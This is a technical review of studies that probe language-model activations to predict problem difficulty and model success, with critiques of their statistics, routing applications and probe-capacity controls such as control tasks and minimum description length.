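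A model with 80 layers and five candidate tokens gives 400 probes to choose from. Lugoloobi and Russell chose the best probe by its score on the same folds they report, with no separate test set, so some of each score is luck. The effect seems to be small on AMC. Lugoloobi and colleagues later used a separate test set, and their probe on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B still reached 0.85, compared with the 0.82 that Lugoloobi and Russell had reported for the model of that name. The later probe had more training questions, which may explain its higher score.

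### How much model size matters

To measure the effect of size, Lugoloobi and Russell fitted a power law to the gap between each model's best score and a perfect correlation:

1 − ρ = C · N^(−α)

N is the number of parameters, C is a constant, and a larger α means faster improvement. The exponent α is 0.066 for Codeforces, 0.045 for AMC and 0.020 for GSM8K. With α = 0.045, a model ten times larger has a gap about 10% smaller, and halving the gap would take a model about five million times larger.

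The fits are also loose. Size explains 40% of the variation in the logarithm of the gap on AMC (R² = 0.40) and 12% on GSM8K, though Lugoloobi and Russell call the AMC relationship strong. Many of the 60 models are also versions of one another, so they aren't 60 independent data points.

The trend holds in some model families but not others. In the Llama models with instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions and hold conversations), the AMC score rises from 0.826 at 1 billion parameters to 0.860 at 3 billion, 0.864 at 8 billion and 0.874 at 70 billion. But Qwen3-4B scores higher than Qwen3-32B (0.871 versus 0.852), and the half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder slightly outscores the 32-billion one.

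Instruction tuning makes a larger difference than size on Codeforces. Llama-3.1-70B's score rises from 0.649 to 0.811 with instruction tuning, while its AMC score hardly changes. One possible reason is that a model without instruction tuning has had little training on the chat-format tokens that close the user's turn, and may not encode information about the question there. But this wouldn't explain why the AMC score changes so little.

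### Does the source of the labels explain the gap?

Lugoloobi and Russell attribute the 0.3 gap between AMC and GSM8K mainly to the source of the labels. They write that models struggle to predict how difficult other language models will find "the same problems". But the two datasets contain different problems and differ in at least three other ways that affect a correlation.

AMC problems cover number theory, geometry, combinatorics and other topics, and an unusual term can indicate that a problem is hard. GSM8K problems are short stories about things like apples, stickers and ages. Their difficulty often comes from the number of steps or an awkward relation between quantities, so a probe has fewer obvious clues to work with.

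GSM8K also covers a narrower range of difficulty. Both scales run from 0 to 1, but the AMC scale covers everything from simple arithmetic to problems near olympiad level, while GSM8K contains only school arithmetic. Problems are easier to rank when their difficulties are far apart. If a probe has a correlation of 0.88 and its errors stay the same size, halving the spread of true difficulties lowers the correlation to 0.68, and cutting the spread to a third lowers it to 0.53, which is already below the best GSM8K score.

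Lugoloobi and Russell mention label noise as another possible explanation, and the figures in *Easy2Hard-Bench* suggest that its effect is large. The labels have standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.09 in four published AMC examples and 0.10 to 0.33 in four from GSM8K. If these are typical, even a probe that predicted the true difficulty of every problem perfectly would correlate at only about 0.7 with the GSM8K labels, compared with 0.97 for AMC. The best probes reach 81% of these ceilings on GSM8K and 91% on AMC. An estimate from eight examples is very rough, but it suggests that the real gap may be much smaller than the reported one.

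The two datasets with human labels, AMC and Codeforces, also give different results. In every base model (one without instruction tuning), the Codeforces score is closer to the GSM8K score than to the AMC score. For example, the scores for Qwen3-4B-Base are 0.868 on AMC, 0.585 on Codeforces and 0.540 on GSM8K. If human labels made difficulty easy to decode, the Codeforces score should be much closer to the AMC score.

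The conclusion may still be right. A fair test needs both kinds of label for the same questions, and Lugoloobi and colleagues later collected both for AMC.

### Difficulty ratings on DeepMath

*Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used a different collection, DeepMath-103K. Its 103,000 problems have difficulty levels from 3 to 9. One level 6 problem is to find the smallest possible area of a square with one side on a given line and two corners on a parabola. The level 9 problems include questions from research-level set theory.

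GPT-4o assigned these levels, although Lee and colleagues describe them as human annotations. He, Liang and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepMath-103K* that they gave GPT-4o the contest ratings from Art of Problem Solving as guidelines, had it rate each problem six times, and averaged the results. They acknowledge that this could introduce bias. The labels record how hard a language model judges a problem to be from reading it, not how hard people or models find it to solve. Lee and colleagues do show that several models solve fewer problems as the level rises, so the ratings aren't arbitrary.

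The easy and hard problems also come from different sources, so a probe could use differences in style between them. The collection by He and colleagues combines 95,000 problems at levels 5 to 9, mostly from the forum Math StackExchange, with 8,000 at levels 3 to 5 from an existing training set. If Lee and colleagues sampled uniformly from the whole collection, the source alone would give a Spearman correlation with difficulty of at most about 0.46, which is too low to explain their results by itself. The source would matter more if they drew equal numbers from each level.

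The probe is a plain linear regression on the last token of the problem, taken from the final layer. Since Lee and colleagues didn't search over layers, their scores don't benefit from picking a lucky one. In the revised version of the paper, they compare the probe's predictions with the model's next-token entropy, a measure of how uncertain it is about the first token of its answer:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

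If two tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit. If one has a probability of 97% and the other 3%, it is about 0.2 bits. The table gives the Spearman correlation of each measure with the DeepMath levels.

| Model | Probe | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.846 | 0.599 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.866 | 0.387 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.820 | 0.175 |

The probe does better than entropy in all three models, so it must draw on more than uncertainty about the next token. The comparison is uneven, though, because the probe has thousands of weights fitted to these labels, while entropy is a single number that needs no training. Lee and colleagues also fitted a regression that uses only entropy, but a regression on one number can't change the order of the problems except by reversing it, so it can't improve a rank correlation. Entropy at the first token is also a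 poor measure of uncertainty about the mathematics, because many answers open with a stock phrase whatever the problem. The average surprisal of the problem's own text, or the entropy over a whole answer, would be a stronger baseline. Lee and colleagues also calculate partial correlations, which are a better test of what the probe adds.

The average predictions for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rise from 2.7 at level 3 to 5.6 at level 6 and 9.6 at level 9, slightly faster than the levels themselves. With a correlation of about 0.85, a least-squares probe's predictions should rise by only about 0.7 points per level, because they are pulled towards the mean. The averages probably come from a different probe, or from different problems, than the correlations in the table.

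### Predictions while the model is answering

Lee and colleagues also applied the probe partway through answers by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They cut each answer off at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its length and read the prediction from the last remaining token. The predictions stayed close to their starting values until the 75% mark, with harder problems still getting higher scores, and dropped sharply at the end. Lee and colleagues suggest that they drop because the model has solved the problem by then and no longer faces difficulty.

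If the probe tracked the remaining difficulty, its predictions should fall gradually as the model worked through the steps. A flat line is more consistent with the probe detecting a fixed property of the problem, such as its subject, which remains evident throughout the answer.

The drop could instead come from the type of token the probe is reading. The final token of an answer is usually a full stop or an end marker, and the probe was never fitted to tokens like that, so its output might fall there whatever the model had written. Wrong answers offer a simple check, because the model hasn't solved those problems. If the predictions drop just as far at the end of a wrong answer, the drop has nothing to do with solving the problem. Lee and colleagues don't report results separately for correct and wrong answers.

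Lee and colleagues also followed the probe's predictions token by token through one answer to a level 9 problem. The predicted difficulty stayed around 9, sometimes rising and falling with the entropy and sometimes moving in the opposite direction. In another example, the probe gave high scores to numbers, although the model put nearly all the probability on one next digit. They argue that numbers deserve attention because one wrong digit can make everything after it wrong. That is reasonable for mathematics, but the probe was trained only on whole problems, so its training doesn't establish what a high score for a single digit means.

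### How far the two studies agree

All three of Lee and colleagues' models also appear in the 60-model study, which allows a direct comparison.

| Model | AMC | DeepMath |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.847 | 0.846 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.842 | 0.866 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.864 | 0.820 |

In both studies, a linear probe can rank mathematics problems by difficulty before the model starts to answer. The scores are very similar even though the studies use different problems, labels and probing layers. Llama has the highest score on AMC but the lowest on DeepMath. The differences between models are too small and inconsistent to show that one of these models represents difficulty better than another.

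The agreement also weakens the case for human labels, because GPT-4o produced the DeepMath levels and they are about as easy to decode as the AMC levels. How easily a probe can decode the labels may depend on whether they follow from how hard a problem looks on the page. GPT-4o rated the problems by reading them, and contest organisers choose problems that they expect to suit a given level. Whether a particular model gets a grade-school problem wrong may depend much more on details that no reader would notice.

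The two sets of labels are not fully independent, however, because both draw on contest ratings from Art of Problem Solving. Similar correlations also don't show that the probes detect the same property. Training a probe on one dataset and testing it on the other would be more informative, but neither study did this.

### What small models can already rank

In Lugoloobi and Russell's 60-model study, the probes scored at least 0.82 on every model tested on AMC. They scored 0.832 on Llama-3.2-1B and 0.839 on Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, although models this small can solve few of the harder contest problems. Lugoloobi and colleagues also found no advantage in probing a stronger model. Their probe scored 0.83 to 0.84 on GPT-OSS-20B, slightly below the 0.85 on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

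This suggests that picking up most of the signal takes little mathematical skill. People can often tell that a problem is hard without being able to solve it. Someone who has never entered a contest would probably guess that the question about the 16 × 16 table is harder than the one about cupcakes. Vocabulary alone predicts difficulty fairly well. According to Lugoloobi and colleagues, a linear model given only the words in each problem reaches 0.72 to 0.74 on AMC.

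The probes add about 0.1 to that. This gain might reflect some understanding of the mathematics, but it might also reflect recognition of the contest. HMMT problems are much harder on average than AMC 8 problems, so a probe that could tell the contests apart by their style would rank many pairs correctly. Correlations within each contest would remove this advantage, but Lugoloobi and Russell don't report them.

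The model may also remember the problems from its training data. Contest problems circulate widely online, often with the contest's name and the problem's number, and later problems in the AMC papers tend to be harder. When He and colleagues searched the open datasets from which they built DeepMath, they found matches for 90% of the problems in a benchmark taken from the 2023 AMC contests. A model that had seen a problem labelled as the last in its contest could represent it as hard from its position alone. Memory can't fully explain the results for DeepMath, because He and colleagues published its difficulty levels after the release of Qwen2.5, although many of the forum posts behind the problems are older.

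On Codeforces, the score for instruction-tuned Llama models rises from 0.677 at 1 billion parameters to 0.811 at 70 billion, a much larger gain than on AMC. Larger models may infer something about the required algorithm that smaller ones do not, or they may simply extract more information from long problem statements.

Testing the probe on problems that look alike but differ greatly in difficulty would distinguish these explanations. For example, the smallest positive integers that satisfy x² − 62y² = 1 are x = 63 and y = 8, which a patient student can find by trying values of y in turn. Changing 62 to 61 raises the smallest x to 1,766,319,049, so the student needs a proper method. A probe that relies on vocabulary or contest style would give both problems nearly the same score.

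## Probing for whether the model will succeed

Lugoloobi and colleagues again found human difficulty easier to decode than model difficulty when they had labels of both for the same AMC questions. They also report that a model's success becomes harder to predict when it reasons for longer, but much of the evidence comes from two wrong answers on a 30-question exam.

### Turning sampled answers into labels

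The share of correct answers among K samples estimates a question's true success rate s with a standard error of

√(s(1 − s) / K).

At s = 0.5, this gives the earlier figures of 0.22 for five samples and 0.07 for fifty. With five samples, 19% of these questions get a label of 0.2 or lower and another 19% get 0.8 or higher, although all are equally hard for the model.

This noise limits the score of even a perfect probe. Suppose the true success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Their variance is 1/12, and sampling five answers adds noise with an average variance of 1/30. A probe that predicted every true rate exactly would have a Pearson correlation of √(5/7), or 0.85, with the labels. With fifty samples, the correlation would be 0.98.

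Whether a question is labeled pass or fail depends on the labeling rule as well as on luck. The table shows how often a question would count as solved under each of four rules.

| Rule | s = 0.2 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sampled answer is correct | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| At least three of five are correct | 6% | 50% | 94% |
| At least one of five is correct (Pass@5) | 67% | 97% | over 99% |
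| All of three are correct | 1% | 13% | 51% |

The second row gives the majority vote (Maj@5) when all the wrong answers are the same. If they differ, two matching correct answers can be enough to win. The table omits greedy decoding because it always produces the same answer, so the model gets even a question with a success rate of 0.5 either always right or always wrong. A probe for Pass@5 mainly has to find the questions that a model almost never solves, while a probe for the last rule has to find those it almost always solves.

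### Human and model difficulty on the same questions

The table shows the Spearman correlations of linear probes on AMC. GPT-OSS-20B is an open-weight model from OpenAI that lets users set how long it reasons before answering.

| Model | Answers sampled per question | Human difficulty | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 50 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 50 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
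| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 5 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 5 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 5 | 0.83 | 0.40 |

Human difficulty is easier to decode than the model's success rate in every row, and differences between problem sets can't be the reason. Sampling noise can't explain the gap for the Qwen models either, since with fifty samples it would barely lower a perfect probe's correlation. Noise could explain why low-effort GPT-OSS scores below the Qwen models. If the true success rates were evenly spread, its correlation of 0.58 would be 69% of the highest possible, compared with 65% for the Qwen models.

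Much of human difficulty is evident from the wording alone. The probes improve on a word-based baseline by more for success rate (0.15 to 0.19) than for human difficulty (0.09 to 0.15), so the gap doesn't mean that activations contain less information about the model than about people.

Lugoloobi and colleagues also tested whether the two kinds of probe capture the same information. As GPT-OSS reasons for longer, the correlation between predicted model difficulty and human difficulty falls from about 0.65 to about 0.45. At each effort level, the probe predicts majority-vote failures better than the human labels do. The activations therefore contain information about the model's failures that the human labels lack. This information doesn't have to be self-knowledge, because the probe was fitted to this model's failures. It could learn, for example, that the model is bad at geometry, which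 a single human difficulty score can't express.

### The effect of longer reasoning

Lugoloobi and colleagues report that the AUROC of probes predicting GPT-OSS-20B's majority-vote success falls from 0.78 at low effort to 0.64 at high effort, while the model's accuracy rises from 86.6% to 92.0%. The AUROC is an average over three mathematics sets, but the accuracy is for only one of them, a collection of competition problems called MATH. The separate results for each set, together with those for AMC, show a different pattern.

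| Test set | Questions | Accuracy, low to high effort | AUROC, low | AUROC, medium | AUROC, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 86.6% to 92.0% | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.855 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 90.0% to 94.4% | 0.767 | 0.660 | 0.680 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 40.0% to 93.3% | 0.731 | 0.600 | 0.375 |
| AMC (not in the average) | 2,975 | 60.3% to 83.7% | 0.793 | 0.735 | 0.691 |

On MATH, accuracy rises and the AUROC stays the same. About four fifths of the fall in the average comes from AIME 2025, a contest with 30 questions. At high effort, the model got two of them wrong, which gives 56 pairs of one failure and one success. The probe ranked 21 of these pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.375. With so few failures, the AUROC from random guessing would have a standard deviation of about 0.21, so this result is almost no evidence of how well the probe works.

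Lugoloobi and colleagues write that greedy success is generally easier to predict than majority-vote success, with average scores of 0.84 and 0.76 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. This difference, too, comes mostly from AIME, where the model solved two questions with greedy decoding and five by majority vote. On MATH, the two scores are 0.837 and 0.838.

AMC is much better evidence that longer reasoning matters, because its test set still has almost 500 failures at high effort and the fall from 0.793 to 0.691 is far larger than sampling error. The fall has at least three possible explanations.

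One possible explanation for the fall in AUROC on AMC at high effort is that the probe has few failures to learn from. The AMC training set has only 640 questions, with about 250 failures at low effort and 100 at high effort. MATH has 6,000 training questions and still has about 480 failures at high effort, which may be why its AUROC doesn't fall. One could test this by refitting the low-effort probe with only 100 failures and seeing how much its AUROC drops.

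Fewer failures also lower the highest possible Spearman correlation, because more questions share the same label. If each question were simply solved or unsolved, with a share p unsolved, a perfect ranking would have a correlation of √(3p(1 − p)). With the AMC accuracies above, this maximum is 0.85 at low effort and 0.64 at high effort. The probe's correlations of 0.58 and 0.40 are 68% and 63% of these maximums, so dividing by the maximum removes most of the fall. This estimate is rough because the real labels take six values, not two. It also can't explain a fall in AUROC, which has a maximum of 1 however few failures there are.

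Label noise alone is a weaker explanation. Lugoloobi and colleagues sampled five answers at every effort level, so noise would have to affect the high-effort labels more. This could happen if the remaining failures were mostly questions with a success rate near 0.5, where the majority vote is nearly random. Sampling fifty answers per question for a few hundred questions at each effort level would test this.

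A third explanation is that success comes to depend on reasoning the model hasn't done yet. Lugoloobi and colleagues instead suggest that the information about success is still in the activations but becomes harder for a linear probe to separate. Their comparison of four versions of Qwen2.5-7B gives some support to the idea of unfinished reasoning, though. On MATH, the AUROC is 0.74 for the version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, compared with 0.84 for the instruction-tuned version and 0.85 for the mathematics version. But the base model, which has no such training, scores only 0.77.

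If success really depended on later reasoning, a probe should improve as the reasoning proceeds. The evidence on this is mixed:

- *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.787 from the activation after the first reasoning step, which is 98% of the score for the full reasoning. In Qwen2.5-3B, the gap in probe scores between correct and incorrect reasoning is widest at the first step, but in Qwen2.5-7B it grows from 0.11 to 0.38 along the way.
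- In DeepSeek-R1, according to *Reasoning Theater* (2026), probes can often decode the final answer to general-knowledge questions before the reasoning starts. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the answer becomes decodable much more gradually.
- For a model that passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly, *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports an AUROC of about 0.76 after 48 tokens of reasoning.

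The size of this effect probably depends on the question. A model's answer to an easy question may be fixed from the start, whereas its answer to a hard one may depend on reasoning it hasn't done yet. On programming problems from LiveCodeBench, GPT-OSS's Pass@5 rate barely changes with reasoning effort (77% to 79%), and the probe's AUROC barely changes either (0.71 to 0.69). This suggests that longer reasoning affects the probe's performance mostly when it changes which questions the model fails.

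The MATH result may also be less reassuring than it looks. At high effort, GPT-OSS solved 96.3% of AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 but only 92.0% of MATH problems, which are generally easier. Every AIME answer is a whole number, while MATH answers can be fractions, intervals or expressions. Some of the "failures" on MATH may therefore be correct answers that the grading program rejected because of their format. A probe could predict such failures well from the type of answer the question asks for. The model may also have done better on AIME because it remembers the old problems.

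### What answer length follows

GPT-OSS-20B writes longer answers to AMC problems that people find harder, and the pattern strengthens with reasoning effort. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that the length of the reasoning reflects human difficulty rather than the model's own risk of failure. But their plots also show that success falls as answers get longer, as one would expect if length also tracked difficulty for the model. Separating the two would require checking whether, among problems with the same success rate, the ones people find harder still get longer answers.

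In *Scout Before You Route*, Milios and Pal (2026) fitted linear probes to the activations of a small model, Qwen3-4B, to predict the success and answer length of larger models. Qwen3-4B only reads the question. Among LiveCodeBench problems that the larger models always solved, those with a lower predicted chance of success got longer answers, with Spearman correlations of −0.65 to −0.85 between predicted success and length. Length therefore varies a great deal even among problems the models are unlikely to fail. The result also shows that when a probe is trained to predict success, its predictions can also reflect how much work a problem requires.

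Milios and Pal measured a problem's difficulty by how often the other models solved it. This measure explains about half of the variation in the logarithm of answer length on LiveCodeBench, AIME and CodeContests, and about a third on two more mathematics and programming sets. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions from many subjects, it explains less than a fifth. Knowledge questions can be hard without requiring much reasoning, since a model that was never trained on a fact gains little by reasoning about it.

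### Questions answered from memory

If unfinished reasoning is what makes success hard to predict, trivia questions should be an easier case. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on TriviaQA, a large set of general-knowledge questions. They took one greedy answer per question and averaged the activations at the last token of the question, separately for questions with correct and incorrect answers. The direction from one average to the other is

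w = μ(correct) − μ(incorrect),

and a new question's score is how far its activation lies along w. Unlike logistic regression, this method doesn't adjust the weights to reduce errors, so it has little room to fit noise.

The probes' AUROC on held-out TriviaQA questions ranges from 0.73 to 0.83. The largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, has the highest score, but scores don't rise with size among the other five. The 32-billion-parameter model scores 0.735, about the same as the lowest-scoring 8-billion-parameter model. Scores level off around the middle layers. As few as 160 training questions give robust results, and 2,560 do as well as the full set of more than 48,000.

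These scores are no higher than those on MATH, so success at recall isn't clearly easier to predict than success at mathematics. But the comparison is loose because the two studies use different models and fit their probes differently.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also asked each model how confident it was of answering correctly. These stated confidences had AUROCs of only 0.50 to 0.64 on TriviaQA, so the activations contain information about success that the models don't report. Much of this information is available from the question itself, since a classifier using only an embedding of the question from a separate OpenAI model did better than the probe in five of the six models. The classifier had the advantage of weights optimised for the task. The probe did better than the classifier on most other factual sets, but was close to chance on GSM8K.

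The six models solved only 11% to 44% of the GSM8K problems, far below what models like these usually achieve when they write out their working. The probe was therefore probably predicting whether a model could answer without writing out its working. Lugoloobi and colleagues studied a different task. They also trained their probes on GSM8K itself, and those probes reached 0.77 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

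In a set of questions about birth years, Mistral 7B's correct answers that scored highest along the direction were for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. One of its highest-scoring wrong answers was for A. A. Milne, whose birth year it gave as 1892 instead of 1882. These scores fit a measure of confidence, as the researchers suggest, but they would also fit a measure of how famous someone is.

Some models replied "I don't know" to certain questions, and these questions had even lower scores than those with wrong answers. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues had counted such replies as incorrect when they computed the direction, which partly explains the low scores but not why they were lower than those for other wrong answers. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar contrast. Activations improved the accuracy of predicting whether small models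 would answer correctly by at most about three percentage points over features of the prompt, which is within the noise. They improved the accuracy of predicting whether a model would refuse or make up an answer by more than seven points. Activations may reveal more about whether a model will attempt an answer than about whether the answer will be right.

### A value function over hidden states

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Already Knows*, use the activations from the whole answer during training, although they need only the question at test time. They train a small two-layer network, F, to estimate from the activation at any token how good the finished answer will be. At the last token, the target for F is the answer's reward, which is high if it is correct. At each earlier token, the target is F's own estimate one token later:

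target at token t = γ · F(activation at token t + 1)

The discount factor γ also multiplies the final reward. Over many rounds of training, information about the outcome spreads backward from the end of the answer into the question. The estimate at the end of the question then serves as the prediction. Reinforcement learning uses the same technique, called temporal-difference learning, to estimate how good a position in a game is.

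A discount below 1 would also make the estimate depend on answer length. With γ = 0.99, for example, the value at the start of a correct answer would be 0.82 of the reward if the answer is 20 tokens long, but only 0.13 if it is 200. The network could then score a question as hard simply because its answer is long.

Zhu and colleagues count a question as easy if the model answers it correctly in all three attempts. As the earlier table shows, a question that the model gets right 80% of the time will count as hard about half the time. They found nearly the same classification performance when they required four, five or six correct attempts. But requiring more correct attempts also changes which questions count as easy, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of noise in the labels.

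The AUROCs for two models that accept both images and text vary widely between datasets.

| Dataset | Type of question | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | images, general | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| ScienceQA | school science | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| MathVista | mathematics with images | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| CommonsenseQA | everyday knowledge | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| StrategyQA | yes or no, several steps | 0.73 | 0.71 |
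| GSM8K | grade-school mathematics | 0.67 | 0.68 |

The method beats prompting the model for a difficulty estimate and nearly always beats checking whether repeated answers agree. Zhu and colleagues don't compare it with a linear probe on the question alone, so it's unclear what the activations from the answers contribute. Since F is nonlinear, the results don't show that success is linearly decodable. As in the trivia study, the weakest scores are on GSM8K.

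### Reading one model to predict another

A network that Zhu and colleagues trained on Qwen2.5-7B did no better than chance on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. The same coordinate can mean different things in two models, so this result is unsurprising and doesn't show that each model's activations contain private information about its own failures. To test that, researchers have to train a new probe on one model's activations to predict another model's results.

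Varshney, Surla and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Router*, predicted success for eleven models, including closed ones whose activations outsiders can't access. Linear probes on Qwen3.5-122B's activations predicted success with an AUROC of 0.91 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.84 for GPT-5 and 0.80 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For several open models, a different model's activations gave better predictions than the model's own.

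This weakens the case for treating a successful probe as evidence of self-knowledge. If an outside model's activations predict failure just as well, much of the signal must be about the question rather than the model being tested. But the outside model was often larger and may represent questions in more detail. Fitting a probe to both sets of activations together would show whether a model's own activations improve the prediction.

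The scores also mix several benchmarks, so a probe can score higher by recognising which benchmark a question comes from. On a newer group of models that included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, a nonlinear network had an average AUROC of 0.88. The average fell to 0.64 when Varshney and colleagues left one very hard benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, out of the training data.

Milios and Pal mostly fitted a separate probe for each benchmark, which avoids this problem. Their probes on Qwen3-4B predicted the success of three newer reasoning models (Qwen3-32B, GLM-4.7-Flash and Nemotron-3-Super-120B) with AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.87 on programming, mathematics and knowledge questions. A linear probe can therefore predict success even when the model reasons at length and the probe is fitted on a much smaller model.

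### Choosing a model for each question

Predictions of success are useful for routing, which means choosing a model for each question before any model starts to answer. Lugoloobi and colleagues send each question to the model with the highest value of

p − λc,

where p is the predicted probability of success, c is the model's average cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much cost matters. Suppose a cheap model has p = 0.80 and c = 0.1, and an expensive one has p = 0.95 and c = 1. With λ = 0.1, the scores are 0.79 and 0.85, so the expensive model gets the question. With λ = 0.2, they are 0.78 and 0.75, and the cheap one gets it.

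The table shows results on MATH for five options: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model, and GPT-OSS-20B at three effort levels.

| Strategy | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort, for every question | 86.6% | $4.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort, for every question | 91.4% | $11.78 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort, for every question | 92.0% | $40.00 |
| Router, λ = 0.1 | 92.1% | $12.56 |
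| Router, λ = 0 | 93.1% | $26.18 |
| Perfect knowledge of which models will succeed | 95.7% | $6.44 |

With λ = 0.1, the router matches the accuracy of the best single option at about 70% lower cost. However, medium effort alone saves 71% and loses only 0.6 points of accuracy. The router is 0.7 points more accurate than medium effort and costs slightly more, but each of these accuracy figures has a standard error of about 0.4 points. The result with λ = 0 is better evidence that the probes help, because the router is then more accurate than any option used alone and costs about a third less than high effort. On GSM8K, sending every question to Qwen2.5-Math-7B is as accurate as using the router and slightly cheaper.

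Varshney and colleagues report a 74% saving relative to the most expensive of their eleven models, and accuracy 10.9 points above the best single model. For the newer group of nine models, which includes GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the accuracy gain is only 1.2 points and the saving is 29%. All nine answered more than half of the questions correctly, so there was less to gain from choosing between them.

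A router should also beat a random mix of models with the same average cost, since a random mix needs no predictions. Milios and Pal made this comparison with GPT-OSS models and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. At the same accuracy, their router cost 15% to 47% less than the best random mix on six of nine datasets, and about the same on the other three. On MMLU-Pro and AIME, the router had to predict answer length as well as success to beat the random mix. When it used each model's typical answer length instead, the same success predictions did no better than the random mix. Even when it ignored cost, the router was 0.2 to 2.7 points less accurate than the best single model on seven of the nine datasets.

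## Controls for the capacity of the probe

A probe's score depends partly on what the activations contain and partly on what the probe learns during training. With enough weights and training examples, a probe might learn to compute difficulty from activations that represent only the words of the prompt. Researchers have developed several controls for this, mostly in studies of single words, and not all of them apply to whole prompts.

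### More weights than examples

A linear probe with more weights than training examples can usually fit any labels. Lugoloobi and Russell fitted each probe to 400 of their 500 questions at a time. Activations in their 70-billion-parameter Llama models have 8,192 dimensions, so the probes on those models had far more weights than training examples.

Yao and colleagues trained probes with at most 5,120 dimensions on 250,000 passages. If the labels were random, a least-squares probe would explain about 2% (5,120/250,000) of the variance in its training data, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.14.

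On new inputs, both probes' predictions would have a correlation of about zero with random labels, because the training data contains no information about those labels. Held-out testing therefore rules out success through fitting noise, however many weights the probe has.

Accuracy on new texts doesn't rule out that the probe learned a genuine rule by itself. Suppose the activations recorded only which words a text contains. From enough examples, a probe could learn that "integral" adds two points of difficulty and "apples" subtracts one. It would then predict the difficulty of new texts fairly well, even though the language model had no estimate of difficulty.

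The larger dataset is more worrying because a quarter of a million passages are plenty for learning the weights of thousands of words, while 400 questions cover far fewer. A probe overfits more easily on a small training set, but it is also less able to learn a complicated rule from scratch.

### Random tags for words

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tried to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They probed ELMo, a language model with recurrent layers, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. They built their control task in three steps:

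1. For each distinct word in the vocabulary, draw one of the 45 tags at random, with roughly the frequencies of the real tags.
2. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the context.
3. Train a probe of the same design on these labels and test it on new sentences.

In the control task, each word gets a random tag that stays the same in every sentence, so "cat" might be tagged as an adverb everywhere. Grammar doesn't predict these tags, so the probe has to memorise each word's tag. It can do well on new sentences only because they contain words it saw in training. Its highest possible accuracy is the share of test words that also occurred in training, plus any correct guesses on the rest.

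Selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The four probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the large nonlinear ones memorise far more random tags. Even the linear probe gets 71% of the random tags right, so a linear probe can learn a lot by itself. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raises selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to restrain a probe, but it didn't reliably help.

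The nonlinear probe also often labelled singular names ending in "s" as plural, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." The linear probe mostly avoided this mistake. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the nonlinear probe combined separate signs that a word is plural and that it is a name, which ELMo may never have done.

Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 versus 31.4). Hewitt and Liang explain that individual words are easier to identify in the first layer, so the probe can rely on them more. Difficulty probes that do well on early layers might also be relying on individual words.

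Some researchers dispute what selectivity measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) points out that the best solution to the control task is a lookup table with no trained weights, and that remembering words is a legitimate part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) prompts the language model itself for the tags. This method got 74.5% of random tags right, about 20 points below its accuracy on real tags. That gap would make it the least selective method in the comparison, although other tests suggested otherwise. The paper questions the assumption that success on random tags comes from the probe alone. If a model's activations make words easy to identify, they also make random tags easy to learn, so selectivity is safer for comparing probes on the same activations than for comparing models.

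### Measuring the effort of learning

A probe's accuracy doesn't show how much effort it took to reach. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure both accuracy and effort by treating the probe as a way to compress the labels. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe they share gives the true label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit at 50% and 0.15 bits at 90%.

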